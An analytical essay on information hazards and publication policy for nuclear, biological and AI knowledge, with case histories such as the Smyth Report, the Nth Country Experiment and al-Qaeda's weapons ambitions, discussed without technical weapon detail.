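# Does publishing dangerous technical knowledge raise catastrophic risk when weapons also need industrial inputs?

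## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Scientists publish most of what they find, and nearly all of it is useful or harmless. A small part could help somebody build a weapon that kills on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Governments, journals and laboratories have argued about that part since at least 1945, when the United States used the first atomic bombs and had to decide how much to tell the world. The argument is harder to settle when a weapon needs more than knowledge to make. A nuclear bomb needs rare material, a biological weapon needs people with laboratory skill, and the most capable AI systems need enormous computing power.

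The puzzle is clearest for nuclear weapons. If nobody can build a bomb without material that only a few plants can make, what harm does a published design do? Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. The 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists 23 significant uranium-enrichment plants in 14 states, four of them idle or of uncertain status. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control researchers, puts the world's stock of weapon-usable material at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. Russia and the United States own more than nine-tenths of the enriched uranium in that total.

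### Terms

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning, and one example in his *Information Hazards* (2011) is a public blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. People often use the term too loosely, and Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on large-scale risks, has tried to correct this. Because the term refers to a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The harm can also fall on people other than the person who learns the information. Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should suppress it. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can cause harm, but deliberately did not estimate how common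 those harms are or how they compare with the benefits.

Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter for weapons. A *data hazard* comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the detail, because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. The idea that fission could power a bomb was one, and so was the demonstration that such a bomb worked. Every nuclear weapons programme since Hiroshima has started out knowing that a bomb is possible. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among countless options, and loud discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search. Attempts at suppression can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*,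 a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Scarce inputs reduce some of these hazards more than others. A missing input can make detailed data useless to someone who has it. It reduces an attention hazard less, because a person who learns that they can't make one weapon may look for another whose ingredients are easier to get.

*Explicit knowledge* is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have not written down and perhaps cannot. Both definitions come from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007). The blueprints that Soviet spies took from the American bomb project were explicit knowledge. Building an early cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms, often took tacit knowledge as well.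 The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one without hiring somebody who had worked at Berkeley (Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* [weapons of mass destruction]).

An *industrial input* is any physical or organisational requirement of production other than knowledge. Dennis gives an admittedly incomplete list for a nuclear weapon: fissile material, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. The *bottleneck* is whichever requirement most limits a given actor's chance of success, and it differs between actors. For a terrorist group with a drawing but no uranium, the bottleneck is uranium. Japan, by contrast, owns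 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, so a worldwide shortage of fissile material is not what keeps it from having a bomb. Most of that plutonium is stored in France and Britain, and all of it is under international safeguards.

*Uplift* is how much new information increases an actor's chance of success or the harm it can do. A manual gives no uplift to an engineer who could have written it or to a reader who cannot follow it. The engineer is a case of *counterfactual possession*, in which the actor would have obtained the knowledge anyway. The reader lacks *absorptive capacity*, which is the ability to understand published knowledge and use it.

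People who agree on the facts can still disagree about uplift, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an actor succeeds only if it obtains both the written knowledge, with probability *K*, and everything else, with probability *I*, so that its chance of success is *K* × *I*. A publication then raises *K* from 1/2 to 1. If *I* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of success rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. If *I* is 1 in 10, it rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, an absolute gain a hundred times larger. The publication doubles the actor's chance in both cases. In the first case, one person can truthfully say that it doubled the risk, and another that it added almost nothing.

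The multiplication also treats *K* and *I* as independent, but publications on how to make the scarce input raise both. Carrigan makes this point about nuclear programmes, arguing that people with the right knowledge can produce more material even if governments cut off the supply completely.

The *offence-defence balance* is a term from international relations for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply it to a piece of knowledge. They ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and set out the factors that decide this. For instance, news of a software flaw usually favours the defender, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet.

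*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker or by making the attack likely to fail. *Born Secret*, a book on nuclear secrecy, equates it with the threat of retaliation, which is deterrence by punishment. A government that expects a nuclear reply has a strong reason not to strike first. Deterrence by denial discourages attackers by making them expect to fail, as a well-guarded vault discourages a thief who expects to be caught at the door. The distinction matters for small groups because threatening punishment does little to deter people who can't be identified or who expect to die in the attack, but a locked vault works as well against them as against anyone else.

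### Two views of publication

On one view, scarce ingredients and the need for skill and organisation are what keep people from building such weapons, and secrecy adds little. Muth (2025) states this view most clearly in *Open-Source Nukes*, which contrasts keeping a recipe secret with controlling its ingredients. A government that wanted to stop people making Chicago-style hot dogs, he says, could try to classify the recipe or could control the pickle relish. For nuclear weapons he would control the ingredients, since he thinks hiding the general design of a 1940s technology is like trying to keep the microwave oven secret forever. He even proposes a public archive of basic weapon designs. Building a weapon also takes skill and organisation. An article in The Independent, a British newspaper, recalls that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos,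 the wartime bomb laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Secrecy also does harm. It takes whole programmes out of public debate, which *Born Secret* regards as incompatible with democracy, and it rewards insiders who draw status and power from their access to secrets. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, quoted by Bostrom, held that openness in peacetime gives a country better results even when military strength is the only measure.

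The opposing view starts from the fact that knowledge is the one requirement nobody can take back. A government can guard its plutonium more closely, but it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Meanwhile, inputs tend to get cheaper. In 2011 Bostrom was already worried that DNA synthesis machines were steadily improving while the genomes of several very dangerous pathogens were in the public domain. Even tacit knowledge can stop being a barrier. Dennis says that the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Scarcity also depends on custody, which can lapse. SIPRI records Iran's highly enriched uranium as under international safeguards in early 2025 and as unsafeguarded by March 2026, after Israeli and American attacks on the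 country's nuclear sites. Finally, a catastrophe may need only a few people who cannot be deterred. Each may have a tiny chance of success, but the total risk grows with the number of people able to try.

Hardly anyone on either side disputes that fissile material is the strongest barrier to a nuclear bomb, or that a determined state can work out an old design for itself. The two sides disagree about how long inputs stay scarce, and about whether biology and AI have any input that acts as a barrier the way fissile material does.

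| Besides knowledge | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Fissile material, which few plants can make | A pathogen, which multiplies once someone has it | Specialised chips and large stores of data |
| Plant and equipment | Enrichment plants, or reactors and separation plants | Laboratory equipment, much of it in ordinary medical or industrial use | Data centres and the electricity to run them |
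| People and organisation | Many kinds of specialist and the management of a very large project | A team with practised laboratory skill | Engineers who can run training at large scale |
| What outsiders can watch | Large sites, and material that inspectors can measure | Rather little, since legitimate laboratories look much the same | Chips and data centres during training, far less afterwards |
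| What a publication can hand over | A design, without the material | A sequence or a method, without the skill | Ideas and code, or the finished system |

The most important difference is in the last row. A journal article can't supply plutonium, but an AI developer can release an *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without repeating the computation that went into training it. Whoever downloads it still needs computers, but far fewer than the developer used. So anyone who claims that industrial inputs make publication safe has to specify what is being published. The claim may hold for a paper describing a training method that only a handful of companies can afford to use, but fail for the model that one of those companies trained with it.

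Biological weapons fall somewhere between the other two cases and don't fit neatly with either. Pathogens are not scarce in the way plutonium is, and much of the equipment is ordinary, so if anything limits access as fissile material does for nuclear weapons, it is human skill. Inspectors cannot weigh or seal skill as they can fissile material. Experiments and historical cases are needed to judge how much protection the need for skill provides, and for how long.

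### Three questions that people often run together

People arguing about publication misunderstand each other when one is thinking of governments and another of terrorists, or when one uses "risk" to mean any attack and another uses it to mean the end of a civilisation. It helps to ask separately whether a publication helps states, whether it helps small groups, and whether it makes a catastrophe more likely.

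The original worry was about states. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified American documents, notes that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a possible world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. A state can raise money, train physicists and wait. Friess and colleagues add that every state with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce fissile material, so whether such a state obtains the material depends on time and political choice. Information that saves it time therefore provides real uplift. Dennis similarly judges that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer,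 and the delay gives other governments a chance to act.

A small group has none of these resources and usually cannot wait for decades. A document that saves a government two years may be useless to a group that lacks the industrial plant it assumes. Publishing a simple method, however, can help a group without helping a state, because a government's scientists would find the method on their own, while a group with little training might never think of it. The fact that states built bombs despite secrecy is therefore very weak evidence about whether secrecy keeps weapons from small groups.

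The scale of harm is a separate question from the number of attacks, because more attacks do not always mean a greater risk of catastrophe. A "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material, can make a district costly to clean up and unpleasant to live in, but it produces no nuclear explosion. Muth leaves dirty bombs out of his argument because the controls he has in mind cannot cover them. A publication that made them easier to build would be harmful but could leave the risk of mass death about the same. A publication that helped one more government build a nuclear arsenal might create no new terrorists and yet make nuclear war somewhat more likely. Bostrom estimates that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people, and thinks that an all-out exchange between NATO and the Soviet Union could have killed more than a billion civilians.

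## How a published fact changes what an attacker can do

A publication can increase harm by giving an attacker an ability they would otherwise lack, or by giving someone the idea for the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe focus on ability, which they split into counterfactual possession (what the attacker would have known anyway) and absorptive capacity (what the attacker can do with what they read).

### What attackers would know anyway

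Attackers can sometimes work out a finding for themselves, and how likely they are to do so depends on who has the expertise. In some fields nearly all of it belongs to people who would never misuse it, while in others potential attackers are as skilled as anyone in the world. SIPRI relied on independent discovery when it defended publishing a long study of chemical and biological warfare, around the time the United States renounced biological weapons. It argued in the preface that secrecy mostly keeps the public ignorant because "Governments find things out for themselves." That is a fair point about governments, but it does not apply to a small private group. Shevlane and Dafoe raise the same objection in the debate over AI-generated propaganda, where some researchers had noted that hostile states can hire their own capable scientists. They reply that one has to consider all wrongdoers,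 not just the most capable.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that whether to publish an easily discovered fact depends on the likely attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, scientists can share the fact widely, because those attackers probably know it already and everyone else benefits. If they are many and unsophisticated, publishing it can be risky, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

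It is hard to estimate what attackers know. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, found that a government does less harm by releasing information terrorists might use when the terrorists probably have it already. As a simple proxy, they suggest asking whether a person could notice the weakness just by looking, and then checking whether an internet search would reveal it. For example, anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol. But finding a gap in what an airport's explosives detectors pick up would take substantial research, so a government should not disclose it.

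Shapiro and Siegel also consider how much research a group can do, which varies with its size and how hard the police are chasing it. The Weather Underground, a small American group that lived in hiding in the 1970s, had almost no research capability. Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s, and the Provisional IRA in rural parts of the Republic of Ireland in the 1970s and 1980s, had safe places to work and assigned people and money to research. A safe haven therefore affects both halves of the framework, because it lets a group discover more on its own and test and use what others publish.

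Officials disagree about how inventive terrorists are. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and one from a state government described colleagues who fear giving terrorists ideas, "as though the terrorists are incapable of thinking of them on their own". The official has a point about obvious targets, but Shapiro and Siegel remark that terrorist cells, with a few famous exceptions, have generally failed to come up with truly innovative ways to attack. If that is right, an analyst who publishes an imaginative attack may give terrorists an idea they would not have had themselves. *Protecting Sensitive Information* calls for self-restraint in this kind of writing and argues that analysts can exercise it without formal limits on speech.

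Attackers can also learn from one another, so once one succeeds, the rest can copy. But the information they share may be poor. In *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2009), René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna found that jihadist manuals on the internet hardly covered biological agents and that their procedures for toxins were useless. A scientific paper might help attackers in such a community simply because it is correct.

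### The excuse that somebody else will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish a finding should ask what the whole field ought to do, and should disregard the prospect that another group will publish it soon. That prospect is also a kind of counterfactual possession, and scientists often cite it to argue that holding back a finding is pointless.

Suppose ten laboratories each hold the same dangerous result. Each correctly reasons that the other nine will publish it and that its own silence would change nothing, so all ten publish. Each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference, but if all ten had kept quiet, the result would not have been published.

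The release of GPT-2 provides a partial test. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced this text-generating model but held back the larger trained versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and released their copy, partly to demonstrate that withholding it was futile. They were right that someone else would publish, but they belonged to the research community whose behaviour was in question, and a shared norm of restraint would have applied to them as well. Their success showed that a capable attacker could have built the model, but not that an incapable one could have, and their release made it available to both. The replication is also weak evidence about whether outsiders would have had the original idea, because OpenAI had already published part of the work. Shevlane and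 Dafoe make this distinction, noting that many people may be able to rebuild a system from a paper when very few could have had the insight in it.

The field-wide question still has a weakness, because laboratories decide what to publish individually, not as a field. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists chose not to publish, and that funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public. If some laboratories will always publish, restraint by the others only delays publication. The delay may be useful if someone uses the time to prepare, but it is a smaller benefit than Shevlane and Dafoe's question suggests. Restraint looks realistic when three laboratories could produce a result, but much less realistic when there are three hundred.

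Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the related excuse that a paper adds little to what is already in print. That exclusion is harder to accept, because a field can choose what to publish next but cannot withdraw the existing literature. Lewis and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that information is highly risky only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. Still, the exclusion guards against a real error, since many papers that each add a small part of a method can together supply all of it. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a better remedy elsewhere in the paper, which is to judge a line of research and the work likely to follow from it. For example, people had objected that GPT-2's output was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but within months other researchers had begun to remove that weakness. It seems right to account for what is already public, and then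 to assess a new paper together with its likely successors.

### Who can use what they read

Attackers' absorptive capacity, meaning their ability to take in and apply published research, depends on whether they read it, how much work it saves them, and whether they can adapt knowledge meant for another purpose.

Some attackers certainly consult the technical literature. Pita and Gunaratna quote an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on biological and chemical weapons, and he passed on references from it, including articles in leading scientific and medical journals. He also wrote that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, so he evidently thought the literature was useful but not sufficient.

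Shevlane and Dafoe use the term *sufficiency* for how much of an attacker's task a publication completes. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) sets out a scale for software that runs from the bare idea through a concept paper, sketches of the code, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product that anyone can use. The less a researcher shares, the more expertise a reader needs to reproduce the result. Hagendorff expected the need for expertise to fall anyway, a process he calls "deskilling", and in 2019 he could already list public websites that wrote fake news to order. Publishing a paper without its code may not restrict access for long either, since other people often respond by writing the code. For a physical weapon, the scale ends before the ready-made product, because even a reader with complete documents has to find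 the material and build the weapon.

Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help an attacker. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" describes Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for them. The paper reports that filtering out the articles the detector recognised left ones that were harder to catch, at least until the detector had trained on many new examples. An attacker with access to a detector can do the same before sending anything out.

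Together, counterfactual possession and absorptive capacity imply that publication most helps actors in the middle range of capability. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", where actors can apply the knowledge but can't discover it. An actor's gain from publication is the chance that it could use the knowledge if given it, minus the chance that it would have found and used the knowledge anyway. Some invented numbers approximate the curve they draw: a beginner might gain 0.05 (0.05 minus 0), a trained but unoriginal team 0.6 (0.7 minus 0.1), and a leading national laboratory 0.05 (1 minus 0.95).

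Which attackers gain from a publication depends on what it contains. Some discoveries are beyond all but a handful of the world's best scientists. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". Even very capable actors gain from publication here, because they would not have made the discovery themselves. At the other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after amateur hackers who run programs that other people wrote. A working program that exploits a software flaw takes almost no skill to use, so publishing one helps even beginners. A single AI paper can help several groups at once: a new insight helps strong teams that just missed it, code helps weaker teams that could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not have paid for the training.

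Scarce inputs reduce the number of actors who could use a published fact but could not have worked it out themselves, because using it also requires getting the inputs. Consider an old nuclear design. The actors with fissile material are mostly governments whose scientists could work the design out, and the actors who could not work it out mostly have no fissile material. If this were true without exception, nobody would be in that group, and Muth would be right that publishing such designs is close to harmless. The group has members only if fissile material can reach people who know little physics, for example by theft.

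### Which missing piece matters most

A dangerous project usually needs several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues argue that the hardest one to discover is the most hazardous to publish. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a project needs four pieces, and a group has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of three of them but only a 10 per cent chance of finding the last. Its chance of finding all four is about 7 per cent. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises this to about 8 per cent, while publishing the hard one raises it to about 73 per cent. Lewis and colleagues say that the hard piece may be a general innovation with many uses, or the tacit knowledge needed to carry out a technique, rather than an experimental result, so a list of forbidden experiments would miss it.

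Lewis and colleagues add that each piece of information is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown. This reassures a scientist who publishes early only for a while, because the other pieces may be discovered later and the first cannot be taken back. Information about a technique that is about to become much cheaper is also more hazardous than current prices suggest, so they want publishers to consider a hazard's likely future as well as its present level. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they usually favour caution, because underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it.

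Another of their principles applies directly to industrial inputs. Some information can substitute for a resource that an attacker lacks, such as money, time, equipment or skill, and it is especially hazardous when that resource, rather than knowledge, is what holds attackers back. An easier way around the step where an attacker is stuck could help it far more than a more detailed account of something it already understands.

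How dangerous a fact is depends on who learns it, because actors get stuck at different steps. Lewis and colleagues point out that only large, state-like actors could build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Biology has a mixture of constraints, and a finding that would help a hostile government might be useless to a terrorist.

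The same group can face different obstacles with different weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and technical equipment. According to a RAND Corporation study that Shapiro and Siegel cite, one of its chemists reportedly worked out how to make another nerve agent only after finding a missing piece of information in a chemistry magazine. With anthrax, the cult acquired only a harmless strain used for vaccines, and its attempt to spread it in 1993 failed. A published article could not have supplied the harmful strain it lacked.

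### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who say that material is "the bottleneck" can mean at least three different things, which lead to very different conclusions about the risk from publication. All the numbers in the following example are invented. In each case, a publication raises an attacker's knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8.

In a *hard gate*, an attacker's capability equals the smaller of its knowledge and its material, each measured as a fraction of what the weapon needs. If material is at 0.1 and knowledge is already at least 0.1, publication leaves capability at 0.1.

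In a *chain of chances*, the numbers are probabilities that multiply together, like *K* and *I* in the earlier example. Publication then quadruples the risk, no matter how small the chance of getting the material is.

In *substitution*, the publication also makes the material step easier. Here it triples the chance of getting the material, from 0.01 to 0.03.

| Meaning of "bottleneck" | Before publication | After publication | Change |
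|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | smaller of 0.2 and 0.1 = 0.1 | smaller of 0.8 and 0.1 = 0.1 | None |
| Chain of chances | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | Four times |
| Substitution | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 | Twelve times |

The hard gate and the chain of chances can describe the same world. If ten of 1,000 groups will get the material and 990 never will, publication changes nothing for the 990, as the hard gate implies. Among the other ten, it raises the expected number of successes from two to eight. The average chance of success across all 1,000 groups therefore rises from 0.002 to 0.008, as in the chain of chances. So a person who says a design is useless without material and a person who says publishing it quadruples the risk may both be right, because the first is considering a group known to have no material and the second doesn't know which groups will get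 some.

The ten groups are unlikely to be typical, however. People able to steal or make a closely guarded material are probably better organised than most, and may already understand the design or know someone who does. If each group's chance of having the knowledge was already 0.7 and publication raised it to 0.9, the expected number of successes would rise from seven to nine, an increase of less than a third. The effect of publication therefore depends on how much knowledge is missing among those who could get the material. An estimate based on the average for everyone who might wish to attack will tend to exaggerate it.

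Even when a shortage of material strictly limits what a group can do, that limit can ease later. If material rises from 0.1 to 0.5 some years after publication, a group with the old level of knowledge reaches 0.2, while a group with the published knowledge reaches 0.5. The publication made no difference when it came out, but it now more than doubles what the group can do. Anyone who defends a publication because material is scarce is therefore predicting how long it will stay scarce.

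Different evidence would support each case. Evidence for a hard gate would be programmes that had all the knowledge they needed but made no progress for lack of material, along with inventories good enough to show that outsiders could not have obtained any. Evidence for a chain of chances would be cases where people got the material, or everything else they needed, and then failed because they did not know what to do next. The chemistry magazine story is a small example, though it rests on one report. Substitution is the easiest to test directly, because researchers can give the information to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how well they perform the practical step itself. A written exam would not be enough, since it measures only the knowledge that everyone agrees a publication can supply.

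### How publicity can change what people want to do

So far we have taken the attacker's aims as fixed, but publicity can also change them without teaching any technique. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of what Bostrom calls attention hazards, both involving people who were trying to reduce a danger.

The earlier example is the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925 to ban the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It is barely a page long and contains no technical information. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that it did not itself stop states from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan concluded from the public renunciation that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and this inspired the programme that Japan used in the Second World War. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial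 Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* attributes this reasoning to Ishii Shiro, who led Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit. Ishii thought that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw might benefit a country that wanted to expand. He already had this motive when he began travelling through Europe in the spring of 1928 to collect research on biological warfare techniques.

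It is hard to say how much the treaty mattered, because Ishii also argued that bacteria would be cheaper to produce than conventional weapons, and that might have persuaded his superiors without any treaty. Keeping silent about these weapons would also have had a drawback, since Zanders credits the Protocol with laying the foundations for the complete bans on chemical and biological weapons that followed decades later.

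In April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to make from easily available materials. A journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. Al-Zawahiri and Atif began a chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999.

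This is unusually direct evidence, since people seldom write down where they got an idea, but there are other explanations. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises the possibility that frustration with a stalled nuclear effort pushed the group towards biology. In that case, the attackers would have given up on a weapon whose ingredients they could not get and turned to one that seemed easier. The group's general ambition was also older than the message. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. At most, American warnings pointed an existing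 ambition to kill large numbers of people towards a particular weapon.

They certainly did not give al-Qaeda the ability. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained in letters to al-Zawahiri about the lack of money and admitted that he had failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Harmouch says that Rauf and his successor, Yazid Sufaat, did obtain anthrax strains. Pita and Gunaratna, who draw on Rauf's letters and on interviews with intelligence officers, say only that Sufaat could possibly have isolated one from infected cattle. Either way, the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in late 2001, before it had produced a weapon.

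Al-Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that these weapons were simple to make, but they were not simple for al-Qaeda. Exaggerating the ease of an attack may therefore have wasted some of the group's time, a benefit of a sort, but it also left a lasting interest in the weapons that could matter more if they become easier to make. Harmouch cites books published in 2022 and 2023 in which senior al-Qaeda figures still urge followers to acquire such weapons. She also notes that al-Qaeda, in its own commentary on COVID-19, dwelt on how an invisible enemy had ruined the economies of major nations. After a real pandemic, such a group would learn very little from another article about how destructive disease is, but it would learn more from one that identified which disease an amateur could manage, even with every technical detail left out.

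## Nuclear weapon designs when fissile material is scarce

If scarce inputs make publication safe for any weapon, they should do so for nuclear weapons. Governments, students and journalists have been publishing or reconstructing parts of bomb designs since 1945, while fissile material has stayed scarce. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium years before it hired a microbiologist, but it never had a nuclear bomb.

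### The Smyth Report and the "born secret" rule

In June 1945, before any atomic bomb had exploded, a group of scientists on the American project warned the government that the bomb could remain a secret weapon for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. Muth opens his article with a line from their memorandum, the Franck Report.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it became known, told citizens what their government had built and the project's scientists what they could now discuss. According to Dennis, Smyth wrote much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium bomb, and the handling of plutonium was one of the project's real secrets.

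The Soviet Union, the country with the most to gain from the Smyth Report, already had better documents from its spies. Mackenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Soviet intelligence had known about the Western research since September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb test, four years after the report, is therefore almost no evidence of how much the report might have helped a country without spies.

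But Congress then made all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons secret unless the government releases it, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment somebody has the idea, even if they have never worked for the government. Muth points out that a professor who drew a crude bomb on a blackboard could in theory be committing a crime.

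### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, ran an experiment to test how much protection this secrecy gave. The experiment tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could design one from public sources. *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967. The physicists had only recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

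According to the National Security Archive's account of the experiment, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began it, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive power, one that would give a small country some influence in foreign affairs even if it built only a few. They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression. They also needed security clearances, because anything they designed would be secret under the born-secret rule.

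These precautions did not work perfectly. The physicists recorded possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in print, but government reviewers have blacked out the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much the leaks helped.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had their first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished a draft of their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

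Nobody built the weapon, and the "test" of April 1967 was hypothetical. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice called the design workable.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) is unconvinced. He observes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that Frank's remark reached the public through a recollection decades later, and that nothing in the released text indicates that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. In the surviving lines of their critique, Eby and Germain reported that Livermore's own calculations, made with computer programs the physicists did not have, disagreed with two of their figures. They also thought the physicists' confidence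 in the expected explosive power was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, if anything.

Frank had presumably seen the full evaluation, which Wellerstein has not, so his opinion deserves some weight. But his remark is vague, and he had a stake in the project. The experiment is good evidence that able newcomers could produce a design that looked plausible to them and to some experts, but weak evidence that the design would have worked. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

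The organisers also excluded engineering and manufacture, so the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, workshops and factories. In an appendix, C. R. Henry estimated what this would involve and found that making the plutonium would be the largest expense. The plant would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, and perhaps $10 million a year to run. Running it would take several hundred person-years of work each year, compared with three person-years in total for the design.

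That comparison favours the bottleneck view, but only for a country starting with nothing. Suppose a country needs six years to make its material, three years to design a weapon and one more year to build it (these figures are invented). If it designs the weapon while it makes the material, it has a bomb after seven years. A published design saves it no time, because its own designers would finish before the material was ready. A country that already has the material would need four years without the published design and one year with it. Japan already has plutonium, though under safeguards, and Muth himself reports that Iran has enriched enough uranium for several weapons.

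The government still withholds the list of public books and papers that the physicists consulted. The list would save another designer the work of finding them. The National Security Archive is appealing some of the other deletions, but it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

### A student's paper and a magazine article

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, used only public sources to write a paper describing a crude atomic bomb. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him, and newspapers made Phillips briefly famous. The paper got a good grade but the design was never tested, though his story seemed to prove that anybody could design a bomb. According to Wellerstein, critics of both Phillips's design and the Nth Country design objected that a designer working from first principles cannot be confident of the result. The United States and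 the Soviet Union gained their confidence from long series of test explosions.

The best-known legal fight over the born-secret rule concerned the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, put together an account of how the bomb works from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. When the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish his article in 1979, the government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication.

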